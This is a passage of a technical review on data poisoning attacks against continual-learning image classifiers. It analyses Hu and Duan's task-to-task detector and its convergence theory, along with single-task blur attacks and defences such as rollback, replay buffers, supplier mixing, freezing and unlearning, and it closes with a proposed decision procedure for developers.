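Hu and Duan designed their detector with this problem in mind. Their paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, studies learners that penalise changes to the weights, as EWC does. After task $t$, the weights are

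$$w_t = \arg\min_{w}\ \left\{ \mathcal{L}_t(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w - w_{t-1})^\top H_t\,(w - w_{t-1}) \right\}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the average loss on the task's data and the matrix $H_t$ sets how strongly each direction of change is penalised. The attacker knows the current weights and the data, and adds a perturbation to the data of some tasks. Hu and Duan classify attacks in three ways:

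- **Frequency.** A frequent attack poisons a fixed proportion of all $T$ tasks. An infrequent one poisons a fixed number, however long the sequence becomes.
- **Size.** Each attack has a budget $M$, which limits the average squared size of the perturbation. An unbounded budget grows at least in proportion to $T$, and a bounded one grows more slowly.
- **Shift.** A shifted attack moves the data in a consistent direction. A non-shifted one adds noise that averages to zero.

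The defender succeeds if the excess risk, the gap between the model's expected loss and that of the best possible model, shrinks to zero as the number of tasks grows.

| Frequency | Size | Shifted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Convergence with task-to-task verification |
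| Frequent | Bounded | No | Faster convergence with the robust-feature defence |

Blurring a single task counts as infrequent poisoning. It also counts as shifted, because blur changes a given image in the same way every time. Single-task blur therefore most closely matches the row on task-to-task verification. Gaussian noise is non-shifted, apart from the effect of clipping pixel values at 0 and 1.

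### Why frequent shifts defeat regularisation

The impossibility result follows from a model with a single weight. Each clean task supplies one noisy measurement of the true value $w^*$, and the attacker adds a constant $\Delta$ to every measurement. The new weight is a mixture of the old weight and the new measurement. If $c_t$ is the proportion of the old weight that the penalty preserves, the average error after $T$ tasks is

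$$\mathbb{E}[w_T - w^*] = \Delta + (c_1 c_2 \cdots c_T)\,(w_0 - w^* - \Delta)$$

If the product of the $c_t$ shrinks to zero, the error approaches $\Delta$ and the model learns the attacker's value. Otherwise, part of the starting error $w_0 - w^*$ remains forever, even without an attack. No choice of penalty avoids both outcomes. With $c_t = 0.5$ and a correct starting weight, the error is half of $\Delta$ after one task, three quarters after two and over 99.9 per cent after ten.

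When the noise has zero mean, averaging over $T$ tasks reduces its variance by a factor of at most $T$, so the error cannot vanish if the variance of the attacker's noise grows as fast as $T$.

The abstract in Hu and Duan's conference record says that "no defense succeeds" against such attacks, but the theorem is narrower. It states that, for some problems, no method of this regularised form can guarantee convergence. It leaves open whether a method could succeed on other problems, and it does not apply to learners that use something other than regularisation, such as a buffer of trusted images.

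### Task-to-task verification

When attacks are infrequent, the defender can try to find the poisoned tasks and reject them. The obvious check is the size of the latest weight change, $u_t = w_t - w_{t-1}$. But a large change may come from a poisoned task that damages a good model or from a clean task that repairs a damaged one. Hu and Duan call this the attribution dilemma. Their score combines the last two changes so that the effect of everything before them cancels:

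$$d_t = \left\lVert P_t\,u_t - Q_t\,u_{t-1} \right\rVert$$

The matrices $P_t$ and $Q_t$ depend on the penalties and on the curvature of the loss, which is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values for a task.

With a single weight, and with curvature and penalty both equal to 1, each task moves the weight halfway to its own optimum $w_t^*$, the value that task alone would favour. The matrices become the numbers 2 and 1, so the score is

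$$d_t = \left| 2u_t - u_{t-1} \right| = \left| w_t^* - w_{t-1}^* \right|$$

The old weight $w_{t-2}$ has disappeared, and the score is just the distance between the optima of the last two tasks. Suppose earlier attacks have left the weight at 10:

| Optima of the two tasks | Weights | Last change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 10 → 5.5 → 3.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 1, then 4 | 10 → 5.5 → 4.75 | 0.75 | 3 |

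In the top row, the changes from two clean tasks agree and repair earlier damage. The last change is large, but the score is 0. In the bottom row, the second task's change disagrees with the first's. The last change is only a third as large as in the top row, yet the score is 3. A detector that used only the latest change would rate the harmless task as more suspicious.

The score cannot show which of the two tasks is poisoned. If the optima of three consecutive tasks are 1, 4 and 1, both scores are 3, although only the middle task differs. The published algorithm therefore discards both updates after an alarm, but the experiments discarded only the latest one.

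The detector raises an alarm when the score is at least $r$ times the average of the last few scores. In the experiments with shifted attacks on CIFAR-10, Hu and Duan used $r = 2.5$ and the previous five available scores. Someone implementing this has to decide whether to keep flagged scores in the average. If five scores of 1 are followed by an attack with a score of 20, and the 20 replaces one of the 1s, the alarm threshold rises from 2.5 to 12, and a second attack with a score of 10 would be missed.

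Computing the score exactly requires matrices with one row and one column for every weight. The small network in the CIFAR-10 experiment has about 620,000 weights, so the method would have to store more than a trillion numbers. Hu and Duan kept only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, which treats each weight separately, as in the example above.

### What the guarantee covers

To prove convergence, Hu and Duan replace the alarm rule with a threshold that clean tasks will not exceed anywhere in the sequence, with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$. It holds whatever the shape of the noise distribution, which makes it very high. In the single-weight example, with one measurement per task and a noise standard deviation of $\sigma$, the threshold is

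$$\theta = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2T}{\epsilon}}$$

For 100 tasks and $\epsilon = 0.05$, this threshold is about $63\sigma$, while a typical clean score is about $1.4\sigma$. If the noise were known to be normally distributed, a threshold of about $5\sigma$ would limit false alarms equally well. Hu and Duan also derive a lower threshold for noise without heavy tails.

The theorem states that if $K$ tasks are poisoned, the final excess risk is at most of the order of

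$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon\,T}$$

The regulariser in the theorem makes the learner behave much like a running average, which explains the formula. An undetected attack can have a squared size of about $\sigma^2 T/\epsilon$. Averaging over $T$ tasks divides its effect on the weight by $T$, and so divides the squared error by $T^2$, leaving $\sigma^2/(\epsilon T)$. If $K$ attacks push in the same direction, their effects add up and the squared error grows as $K^2$.

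The bound is useful only for long sequences. In the single-weight case with 100 tasks and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the squared error would be about $0.01\sigma^2$ without an attack. One attack could raise it to $0.2\sigma^2$, and ten attacks could raise it to $20\sigma^2$.

### The robust-feature defence

If an attacker poisons nearly every task, rejecting suspicious tasks would leave the model with almost nothing to learn from. For frequent attacks with bounded, non-shifted noise, Hu and Duan therefore keep every task and change the penalty $H_t$.

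They treat the choice as a game. The defender sets the penalty, and the attacker then spends the whole noise budget in the direction where the model reacts most strongly. If a task has $n$ samples, and the curvature and penalty in some direction are $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, the expected squared error $R$ in that direction changes as follows:

$$R_t = \left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \gamma}\right)^2 R_{t-1} + \frac{\gamma\,(\sigma^2 + m)}{n\,(\lambda + \gamma)^2}$$

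where $m$ is the variance the attacker adds. With $\gamma = n = 1$, a penalty of 1 passes on a quarter of the attacker's variance and keeps a quarter of the old squared error. A penalty of 3 passes on only a sixteenth but keeps nine sixteenths of the old error. Stronger protection therefore slows learning.

The defender's best strategy is to adjust the penalty in the most vulnerable directions until the attacker gains equally from all of them. Under EWC's usual penalty, a single direction that the data barely constrain can determine how fast the model converges. The new defence spreads that vulnerability over several directions. The proof that this makes the model converge faster covers only a special case in which the set of protected directions stays fixed.

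This defence does not address blur, which is a shift. The defence is closer in form to Gaussian noise, but the benchmark's noise affects pixels and does not target the directions where the model is most sensitive.

### Experiments with 100 tasks

Hu and Duan tested both defences on images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They shuffled each dataset's 50,000 training images and divided them into 100 tasks of 500. On CIFAR-100, they used a large pre-trained network with frozen weights to turn each image into 768 numbers, called features, and trained only a linear classifier on those features. On CIFAR-10, they trained a small network from scratch.

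The infrequent attack poisoned ten of the 100 tasks. On CIFAR-100, the attacker added 10 to every feature of every training image in those tasks. The size of the shift on CIFAR-10 is not reported. The detection score rose sharply at each attack, and the detector found all ten on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the defence stayed close to that of a run without an attack, while EWC and a replay method based on iCaRL learned more slowly. Accuracy alone gave little sign of the attacks on that dataset.

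They plot the detection results without stating the number of false alarms, so the results cannot be compared directly with the false alarm rate of the activation-angle detector. Ten attacks in 100 tasks is also neither clearly frequent nor clearly infrequent under the theory, which defines those terms by what happens as the sequence grows. A single sequence of fixed length could be an example of either.

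In the frequent attack on CIFAR-100, the attacker could add optimised noise to every task. The robust-feature defence learned faster than EWC and lost less accuracy. The replay method did better than EWC when attacks were rare, but much worse than the regularised methods when every task was open to attack. Hu and Duan attribute this poor result to the replay method's lack of a regularisation term. Its buffer may also have filled up with poisoned examples. In a separate simulation with eight weights and ten tasks, averaged over 500 runs, the defence again reduced the error faster than EWC's penalty did.

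### From linear models to corrupted images

The verification method looks well suited to a single blurred task, but several of its assumptions fail in the class-incremental experiments of Pawlak and colleagues.

The most important assumption is that all tasks share the same true weights. Later clean tasks then reteach what a poisoned task distorted, so the damage fades as tasks accumulate. The convergence proof also requires a fixed proportion of tasks to carry information about every direction. In class-incremental learning, each class appears in only one task, so if blur reduces accuracy on a class from the first task, no later task has images of that class to repair it. The image experiments avoid this difficulty because they shuffle the data before dividing it, which puts a random mixture of all classes into every task.

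New classes also make the score hard to interpret. In the single-weight example, optima of 1 and 4 give a score of 3 whether the second task is poisoned or just different. If each clean task has new classes and therefore a new optimum, the score may be high throughout the sequence. A poisoned task would stand out only if it moved the optimum further than new classes normally do.

The linear theory also assumes that the attacker changes only the labels, whereas single-task corruption changes only the inputs. The general formula for the score allows changes to the inputs, but it is an approximation whose error grows with the square of the perturbation and with the squared distance between the network's weights and the task's optimum. It should work best when the perturbation is small and the model is nearly linear. The frozen network with a linear classifier comes close to meeting these conditions,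 but a ResNet trained for 200 passes on strongly blurred images may not. The attack on CIFAR-100 features is even further from what a supplier could do, because a supplier delivers images and cannot add a constant to the features that the developer's network computes.

The theory covers regularisation that penalises weight changes, as EWC does, but not the distillation loss used by LwF, and most of the evidence of damage comes from LwF.

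The CIFAR-100 sequence with the poisoned fourth task has only six tasks, which gives an alarm rule based on recent averages little data. The score needs two consecutive updates, so by the fourth task there would be at most two earlier scores for comparison, and one of those would involve the network's random starting weights.

Neither paper tests the other's detector. An experiment could run both detectors on the same class-incremental sequences, some with one blurred task and some with none. It would show whether cancelling old damage reduces false alarms after a missed attack, and whether the task-to-task score distinguishes blur from the arrival of new classes.

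## Undoing and limiting the damage

The only published defences Pawlak and colleagues found for continual learners were against backdoors. They note that other poisoning defences could be adapted, but nobody has evaluated them in continual learning. They propose undoing the poisoned task, which protects the other tasks but means the developer loses the new classes.

### Rolling back and skipping a task

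Before each task, the developer saves a copy of the network, called a checkpoint. After training, a detector checks the task. If the detector raises an alarm, the developer restores the checkpoint (a rollback), skips the task and trains on the next one. Pawlak and colleagues tested the detector but did not report a network's accuracy after rollback, so it has to be estimated.

A checkpoint takes little space. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, calculate that a ResNet-32 has 463,504 parameters and takes as much memory as 603 CIFAR images, or about 1.9 megabytes. Besides the weights, the checkpoint must include the batch normalisation statistics and anything the learning method carries from task to task. In their rollback experiments, Hu and Duan restored EWC's stored statistics along with the weights. Otherwise, EWC's penalty would keep protecting weights that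 mattered only for the discarded task.

The main cost is the lost classes. If skipping leaves the other tasks as accurate as in the clean run, total accuracy falls by

$$\frac{a_{n,p}^{clean}}{n}$$

where $a_{n,p}^{clean}$ is the clean run's final accuracy on the skipped task and $n$ is the number of tasks. With LwF on CIFAR-100, this is 61.7 / 6, or about 10.3 points. The table compares the cost of skipping with the total accuracy lost by keeping the poisoned task, both in percentage points.

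| Dataset and method | Skip the task | Keep it: BASE | Keep it: BAIT | Keep it: MULTIBASE | Keep it: MULTIBAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LwF | 10.0 | 2.7 | 14.5 | not run | not run |
| CIFAR-10, LwM | 10.3 | 3.3 | 13.6 | not run | not run |
| CIFAR-10, EWC | 4.0 | gain of 0.4 | 3.4 | not run | not run |
| CIFAR-100, LwF | 10.3 | 9.7 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100, LwM | 10.4 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
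| CIFAR-100, EWC | 6.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, LwF | 7.9 | 11.6 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

Skipping the poisoned task gives a higher total accuracy across tasks in only three of the 22 cases: BAIT on CIFAR-10 with LwF and with LwM, and BASE on Tiny ImageNet. Skipping helps only when the other tasks together lose more points than the attacked network still scores on the poisoned one. Under BASE on CIFAR-100, the other five tasks together lost about 42 points, but the network still classified 45.5 per cent of the poisoned task's test images correctly, so skipping that task would have lowered the total.

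A developer may still prefer to skip the task. On CIFAR-100, rollback would save the 13.3 points that the earlier tasks lost under BASE, and users may already rely on those tasks' classes. The total also gives the first task's 50 classes only as much weight as ten classes elsewhere. If every test image counts equally, skipping loses only 6.2 points, because the skipped task holds a tenth of the classes. With the same weighting, the loss under BASE is about 11 points if the three earlier tasks lost equally. Skipping is better unless the first 50 classes lost less than about one point, but the published tables do not give their loss separately.

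The assumption that skipping a task leaves performance on the others unchanged is only approximately true. Training on one task fewer reduces forgetting and leaves fewer classes to confuse, so the network might perform slightly better on earlier tasks than in the clean run. It might perform slightly worse on later tasks if features learned on the skipped task would have helped with them.

Hu and Duan's good results with rollback do not reflect the harm of losing classes. Each of their 100 tasks contained a random mixture of all the classes, so discarding ten tasks on CIFAR-100 still left about 450 training images per class.

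### False alarms and replacement data

Skipping after a false alarm loses as much accuracy as skipping after a correct one, but there is no attack to undo. With LwF on CIFAR-100, a false alarm would lower accuracy by 10.3 points. On CIFAR-10, a correct BAIT alarm gains 4.5 points and a false one loses 10.0, so automatic skipping raises average accuracy only if more than 69 per cent of alarms are correct. Where skipping lowers accuracy more than the attack does, it would reduce overall accuracy even with a perfect detector.

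If the supplier or someone else can take clean new photographs of the ten classes, however, the developer can roll back, train on them and recover most or all of what was lost. A false alarm then causes only a delay and a second delivery. It therefore makes sense to hold the task after an alarm, leaving the old network in service and keeping the delivered images until someone has looked at them.

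If only some classes are corrupted, the developer can restore the checkpoint and train on the others. For BAIT on CIFAR-100, dropping the five blurred classes would lower accuracy by about 5.1 points if the five sharp ones reached their clean accuracy, while keeping the whole task lowers it by 8.9. Nobody has tested this. This approach would not suit CIFAR-10, where only one class would remain in the task.

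### Keeping images from earlier tasks

A replay buffer limits the damage without a detector. Pawlak and colleagues tested two methods with 2,000 stored images. The first was finetuning (plain sequential training) with the stored images mixed into each session. The second was GDumb (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020), which trains a new network from scratch on the buffer alone. The clean rows give final accuracy in per cent, and the others give the change in percentage points. An asterisk marks figures calculated from the other columns, which could be off by about half a point because of rounding.

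| Method and dataset | Poisoned task's data | Poisoned task | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning, CIFAR-10 | Clean | 74.8 | 73.9 | 86.4 | 79.1 |
| | BASE | −74.8 | +0.8 | +0.5 | −14.5 |
| | BAIT | −39.7* | −0.1 | +0.5 | −7.8 |
| Finetuning, CIFAR-100 | Clean | 42.9 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 47.4 |
| | BASE | −42.9 | +0.6* | +0.4 | −6.8 |
| | BAIT | −22.4 | +0.3* | −0.1 | −3.7 |
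| GDumb, CIFAR-10 | Clean | 68.0 | 66.5 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| | BASE | −67.1 | +4.9* | +2.4 | −10.5 |
| | BAIT | −33.6 | +2.4* | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| GDumb, CIFAR-100 | Clean | 21.5 | 21.8 | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| | BASE | −20.9* | +1.2 | +1.7 | −2.3 |
| | BAIT | −9.0* | +1.1 | +0.1 | −0.9 |

(For GDumb on CIFAR-10 under BASE, the preprint gives the change in the total as −6.8, but its own totals of 66.9 and 56.4 differ by 10.5.)

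The buffer protects the other tasks because the network no longer trains on the poisoned task alone. GDumb never trains on a task in isolation, so its results are weak evidence of how well a buffer protects a network that learns tasks in sequence. The finetuning results are better evidence.

The poisoned classes do worse with a buffer than without one, because under BASE the buffer makes blur a shortcut again. The network keeps learning this shortcut in later sessions from the blurred images stored in the buffer. A developer who rolls back the network must therefore also delete the poisoned task's images from the buffer.

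On CIFAR-100, the buffer mainly changed which classes lost accuracy. Under BASE, finetuning with replay ended at 40.6 per cent and LwF without replay at 39.1, compared with 47.4 and 48.8 on clean data. But damage confined to ten known classes is easier to repair. With a buffer, skipping a BASE task loses almost no additional accuracy, since the network cannot recognise those classes anyway, and clean images of them can be added later.

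A buffer of two thousand CIFAR images takes up about six megabytes, a little more than three ResNet-32 checkpoints. When training on the fourth CIFAR-100 task begins, the buffer holds about 28 images for each of the 70 old classes. Nobody has tested how far it can shrink before blur harms the other tasks again. Hu and Duan kept only five images per class on CIFAR-100, and replay still did better than EWC when attacks were rare, although their attack altered features instead of images.

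Pawlak and colleagues poison only one task in their replay test, so every old image in the buffer is certain to be clean, a guarantee they call unrealistic. A supplier who delivers several tasks could fill part of the buffer with blurred images before the next attack. Testing that would require at least two poisoned tasks in one sequence. BrainWash, which uses optimised noise, increased forgetting even when the buffer was clean, so a buffer that limits the damage from blur may not do so for other attacks.

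### Mixing suppliers and checking with independent images

The developer can also make a corrupted delivery less harmful before training begins. There seems to be no published test of mixing suppliers against this attack, but the partial corruption experiments suggest that a second supplier providing a fifth of every class could prevent most of the damage. Photographs from two suppliers would also differ in ways those experiments did not test.

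The mixing has to happen within each class. Combining ten blurred classes from one supplier with ten sharp classes from another produces a BAIT task of 20 classes. On Tiny ImageNet, where tasks have 20 classes, BAIT did about half as much damage to the total as BASE, so pooling deliveries this way might help somewhat, but with smaller tasks it could make the damage worse.

Mixing suppliers within each class takes time and money because every class needs two sources. A small independent set of validation images is cheaper and would reveal the gap between validation accuracy and true accuracy. Pawlak and colleagues did not use that gap to decide whether to roll back, and no other study seems to have done so for this attack.

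If there are only ten independent images per class, they are more useful for testing than for training. Adding them to the training set would probably do little good, because 98 per cent of a CIFAR-100 class would still be corrupted. Someone with a hundred per class could use most of them for training and keep the rest for testing.

### Augmentation with corrupted images

Another idea is to blur or add noise to some images in every task so that the network learns to ignore these corruptions. Pawlak and colleagues used data augmentation from an exemplar-free method called FeTrIL in their runs, and the attacks still worked. They did not test augmentation with the benchmark's corruptions as a defence. Wang and colleagues' MetaMix (2023) uses data transformations to make continual learners robust to corruption, but there seem to be no results for it against a single poisoned task.

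Augmentation is unlikely to remove the BAIT shortcut, because it can blur a sharp image but cannot sharpen a blurred one. Suppose the developer blurs a random half of all training images in a ten-class CIFAR-100 task with five blurred classes:

| Appearance in training | Images from blurred classes | Images from sharp classes |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Sharp | 0 | 1,250 |

Sharp training images still come from only one half of the classes, although blurred ones can now come from either. Since the test images are sharp, the network could keep assigning them to that half. Blurring every image would remove this cue, but also detail the network needs.

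Augmentation in earlier tasks is more likely to work against BASE. If the old network has already learned to classify blurred pictures, its responses to a blurred task may give LwF better distillation targets. This is only a prediction, and the developer would have to check that the extra blur does not lower clean accuracy too much.

### Frozen and pre-trained networks

Freezing the whole network would prevent both poisoning and learning. A common compromise is to freeze a pre-trained network, known as the backbone, and train only a linear classifier on the features it computes. The score for class $c$ on image $x$ is then

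$$s_c(x) = w_c^\top \phi(x) + b_c$$

where $\phi(x)$ are the fixed features and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the class's own weights. If the developer also freezes the weights of old classes, a corrupted task cannot change their scores. It can still make a new class score too high on old images, as may have happened with BAIT on CIFAR-10. But deleting the new classes' weights removes that error completely. This works even several tasks later, provided each task's training loss included only its own classes.

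There is little experimental evidence that freezing a pre-trained network limits the damage. Hu and Duan found that a linear classifier on a frozen, pre-trained network kept more stable accuracy under attack than a small network trained from scratch, and they credit the pre-trained features. However, the two systems learned different datasets. The attacker also shifted the frozen system's features directly, so the experiment does not show how a frozen network responds to blurred pictures. No study seems to have tested single-task blur on a frozen network. A developer who uses a frozen network must also trust whoever trained it, and its features may suit the new classes poorly.

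Freezing only part of the network might reduce accuracy less than freezing all of it. Zhou and colleagues found that shallow layers change little in class-incremental learning and deep layers change much more. Their method shares the shallow layers between tasks and adds new deep ones. It is unknown whether this would limit the harm from blur. A stronger penalty on change is not a safe substitute for freezing, because stronger distillation in LwF reduced the loss on later tasks but increased it on earlier ones. Hu and Duan's robust-feature penalty is meant for noise that averages to zero, and the effects of blur do not average to zero.

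### Unlearning a task found too late

Rollback works best right after the poisoned task. If the developer finds the blur only at the end of the CIFAR-100 sequence, restoring the checkpoint from before that task erases what the model learned about 30 classes instead of ten. The model would need retraining on the last two tasks, and an exemplar-free learner may no longer have their images.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining from scratch. Ideally, the resulting network is like one that never saw the data. Restoring a checkpoint achieves this if the developer acts in time, but approximate unlearning methods do less well against poisoning. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) conclude that these methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining.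 According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "unlearning", those tests gave the methods only poisoned samples to forget, and the methods still often failed to remove the behaviour.

Often the developer knows only some of the poisoned samples. Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, call repairing a model in that situation corrective unlearning. In their experiments, they manipulated 1 per cent of the training data, and retraining without four fifths of the manipulated samples did not remove the harm. One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed a backdoor when only a tenth of the manipulated samples were known, but *Potion* (2024) describes its success on that benchmark as limited and the damage to the model as severe.

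The samples are easier to find in a corrupted task, because the task identifies them. The hard part is repairing the other tasks without their data. Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025), in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, note that most unlearning algorithms need data. When they applied conventional algorithms to continual learners, accuracy on the retained tasks fell, and unlearned tasks resurfaced during later learning. Their alternative, UnCLe, needs no old data. It uses a second network to generate separate weights for each task. A class-incremental system would have to identify an image's task before it could choose the weights.

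Repeated unlearning causes further problems. In *CATA* (2026), accuracy on unlearned classes partly recovered after later unlearning requests. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports the same kind of recovery and finds that repeated requests also restrict later updates, making subsequent unlearning less effective. These studies measure whether a network forgets what it should. A developer with a blurred task also needs accuracy to return on the tasks that the blurred one damaged, which none of them tested.

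### A decision procedure

The steps below combine the measures with the best support. No one has tested the whole procedure.

1. Before training, save the network, its normalisation statistics and any data the learning method carries forward. Keep the checkpoints from before the last two or three tasks, since a problem may show up late. Keep each delivery until its checks are finished and, where the law and the contract allow, until the next few tasks have passed theirs.
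2. Store average sharpness, noise and contrast for every class. If old images may be kept, store some for testing and a separate set for replay.
3. Look at about 20 images from each new delivery and compare its classes with the stored averages. This comes before training because it is cheap and may make a rollback unnecessary. Where possible, get part of each class from a second supplier.
4. After training, and before deploying the network or starting the next task, test it on independent images of the new classes and on stored images of the old ones. Run a detector based on changes in the network as an additional check.
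5. If only the detector raises an alarm, hold the task and inspect the images again. Do not skip it automatically, because a false alarm costs a whole task.
6. If the images are faulty or accuracy on independent images is far below validation accuracy, look for the cause. When the cause is corruption, roll back, delete the task's images from any buffer and request replacements. If the fault affects only some classes, consider training on the rest.
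7. If no replacement is available, compare the accuracy still available on the new classes with the losses on the others, giving more weight to classes that users depend on. Roll back if the losses matter more. With a replay buffer, keeping the task is usually acceptable as long as the system does not rely on its predictions for the new classes.
8. If the fault comes to light after further tasks, roll back only if their data is still available for retraining. Otherwise, keep the current network, warn users about the affected classes and collect clean images of them.
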